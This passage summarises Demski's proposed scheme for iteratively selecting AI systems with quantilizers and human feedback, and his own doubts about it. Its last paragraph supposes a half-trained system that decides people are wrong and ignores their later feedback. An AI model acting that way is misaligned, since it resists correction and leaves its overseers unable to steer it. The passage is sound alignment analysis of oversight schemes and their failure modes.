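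Demski's scheme chooses among AI systems that can answer questions, judge other systems and propose a safe range of systems to choose from. People provide the first range and the first way of scoring. The systems chosen in each round provide both for the next, until another round makes no difference. The first round applies human feedback literally, so people can always rule out a system that does something they have condemned. Later rounds can use a more intelligent interpretation of the same feedback.

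Demski himself doubts that quantilizers are the right starting point. The guarantee gets weaker with each round. If nothing else improves, a limit of 1% after the first round becomes 10% after the second and 100% after the third, which is no limit. Better judges might reduce the risk faster than repetition increases it, but he hasn't proved this. A badly chosen judge could also choose worse judges, and the process might settle on values that are consistent with each other but very different from the ones people started with.

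A practical version would also receive human feedback gradually, while learning to interpret it. A half-trained system might become confident that people were wrong about something important and ignore their later feedback. Demski expects that enough human guidance early on would keep the system correcting itself in the right direction, but he says it is difficult to know when it has had enough.
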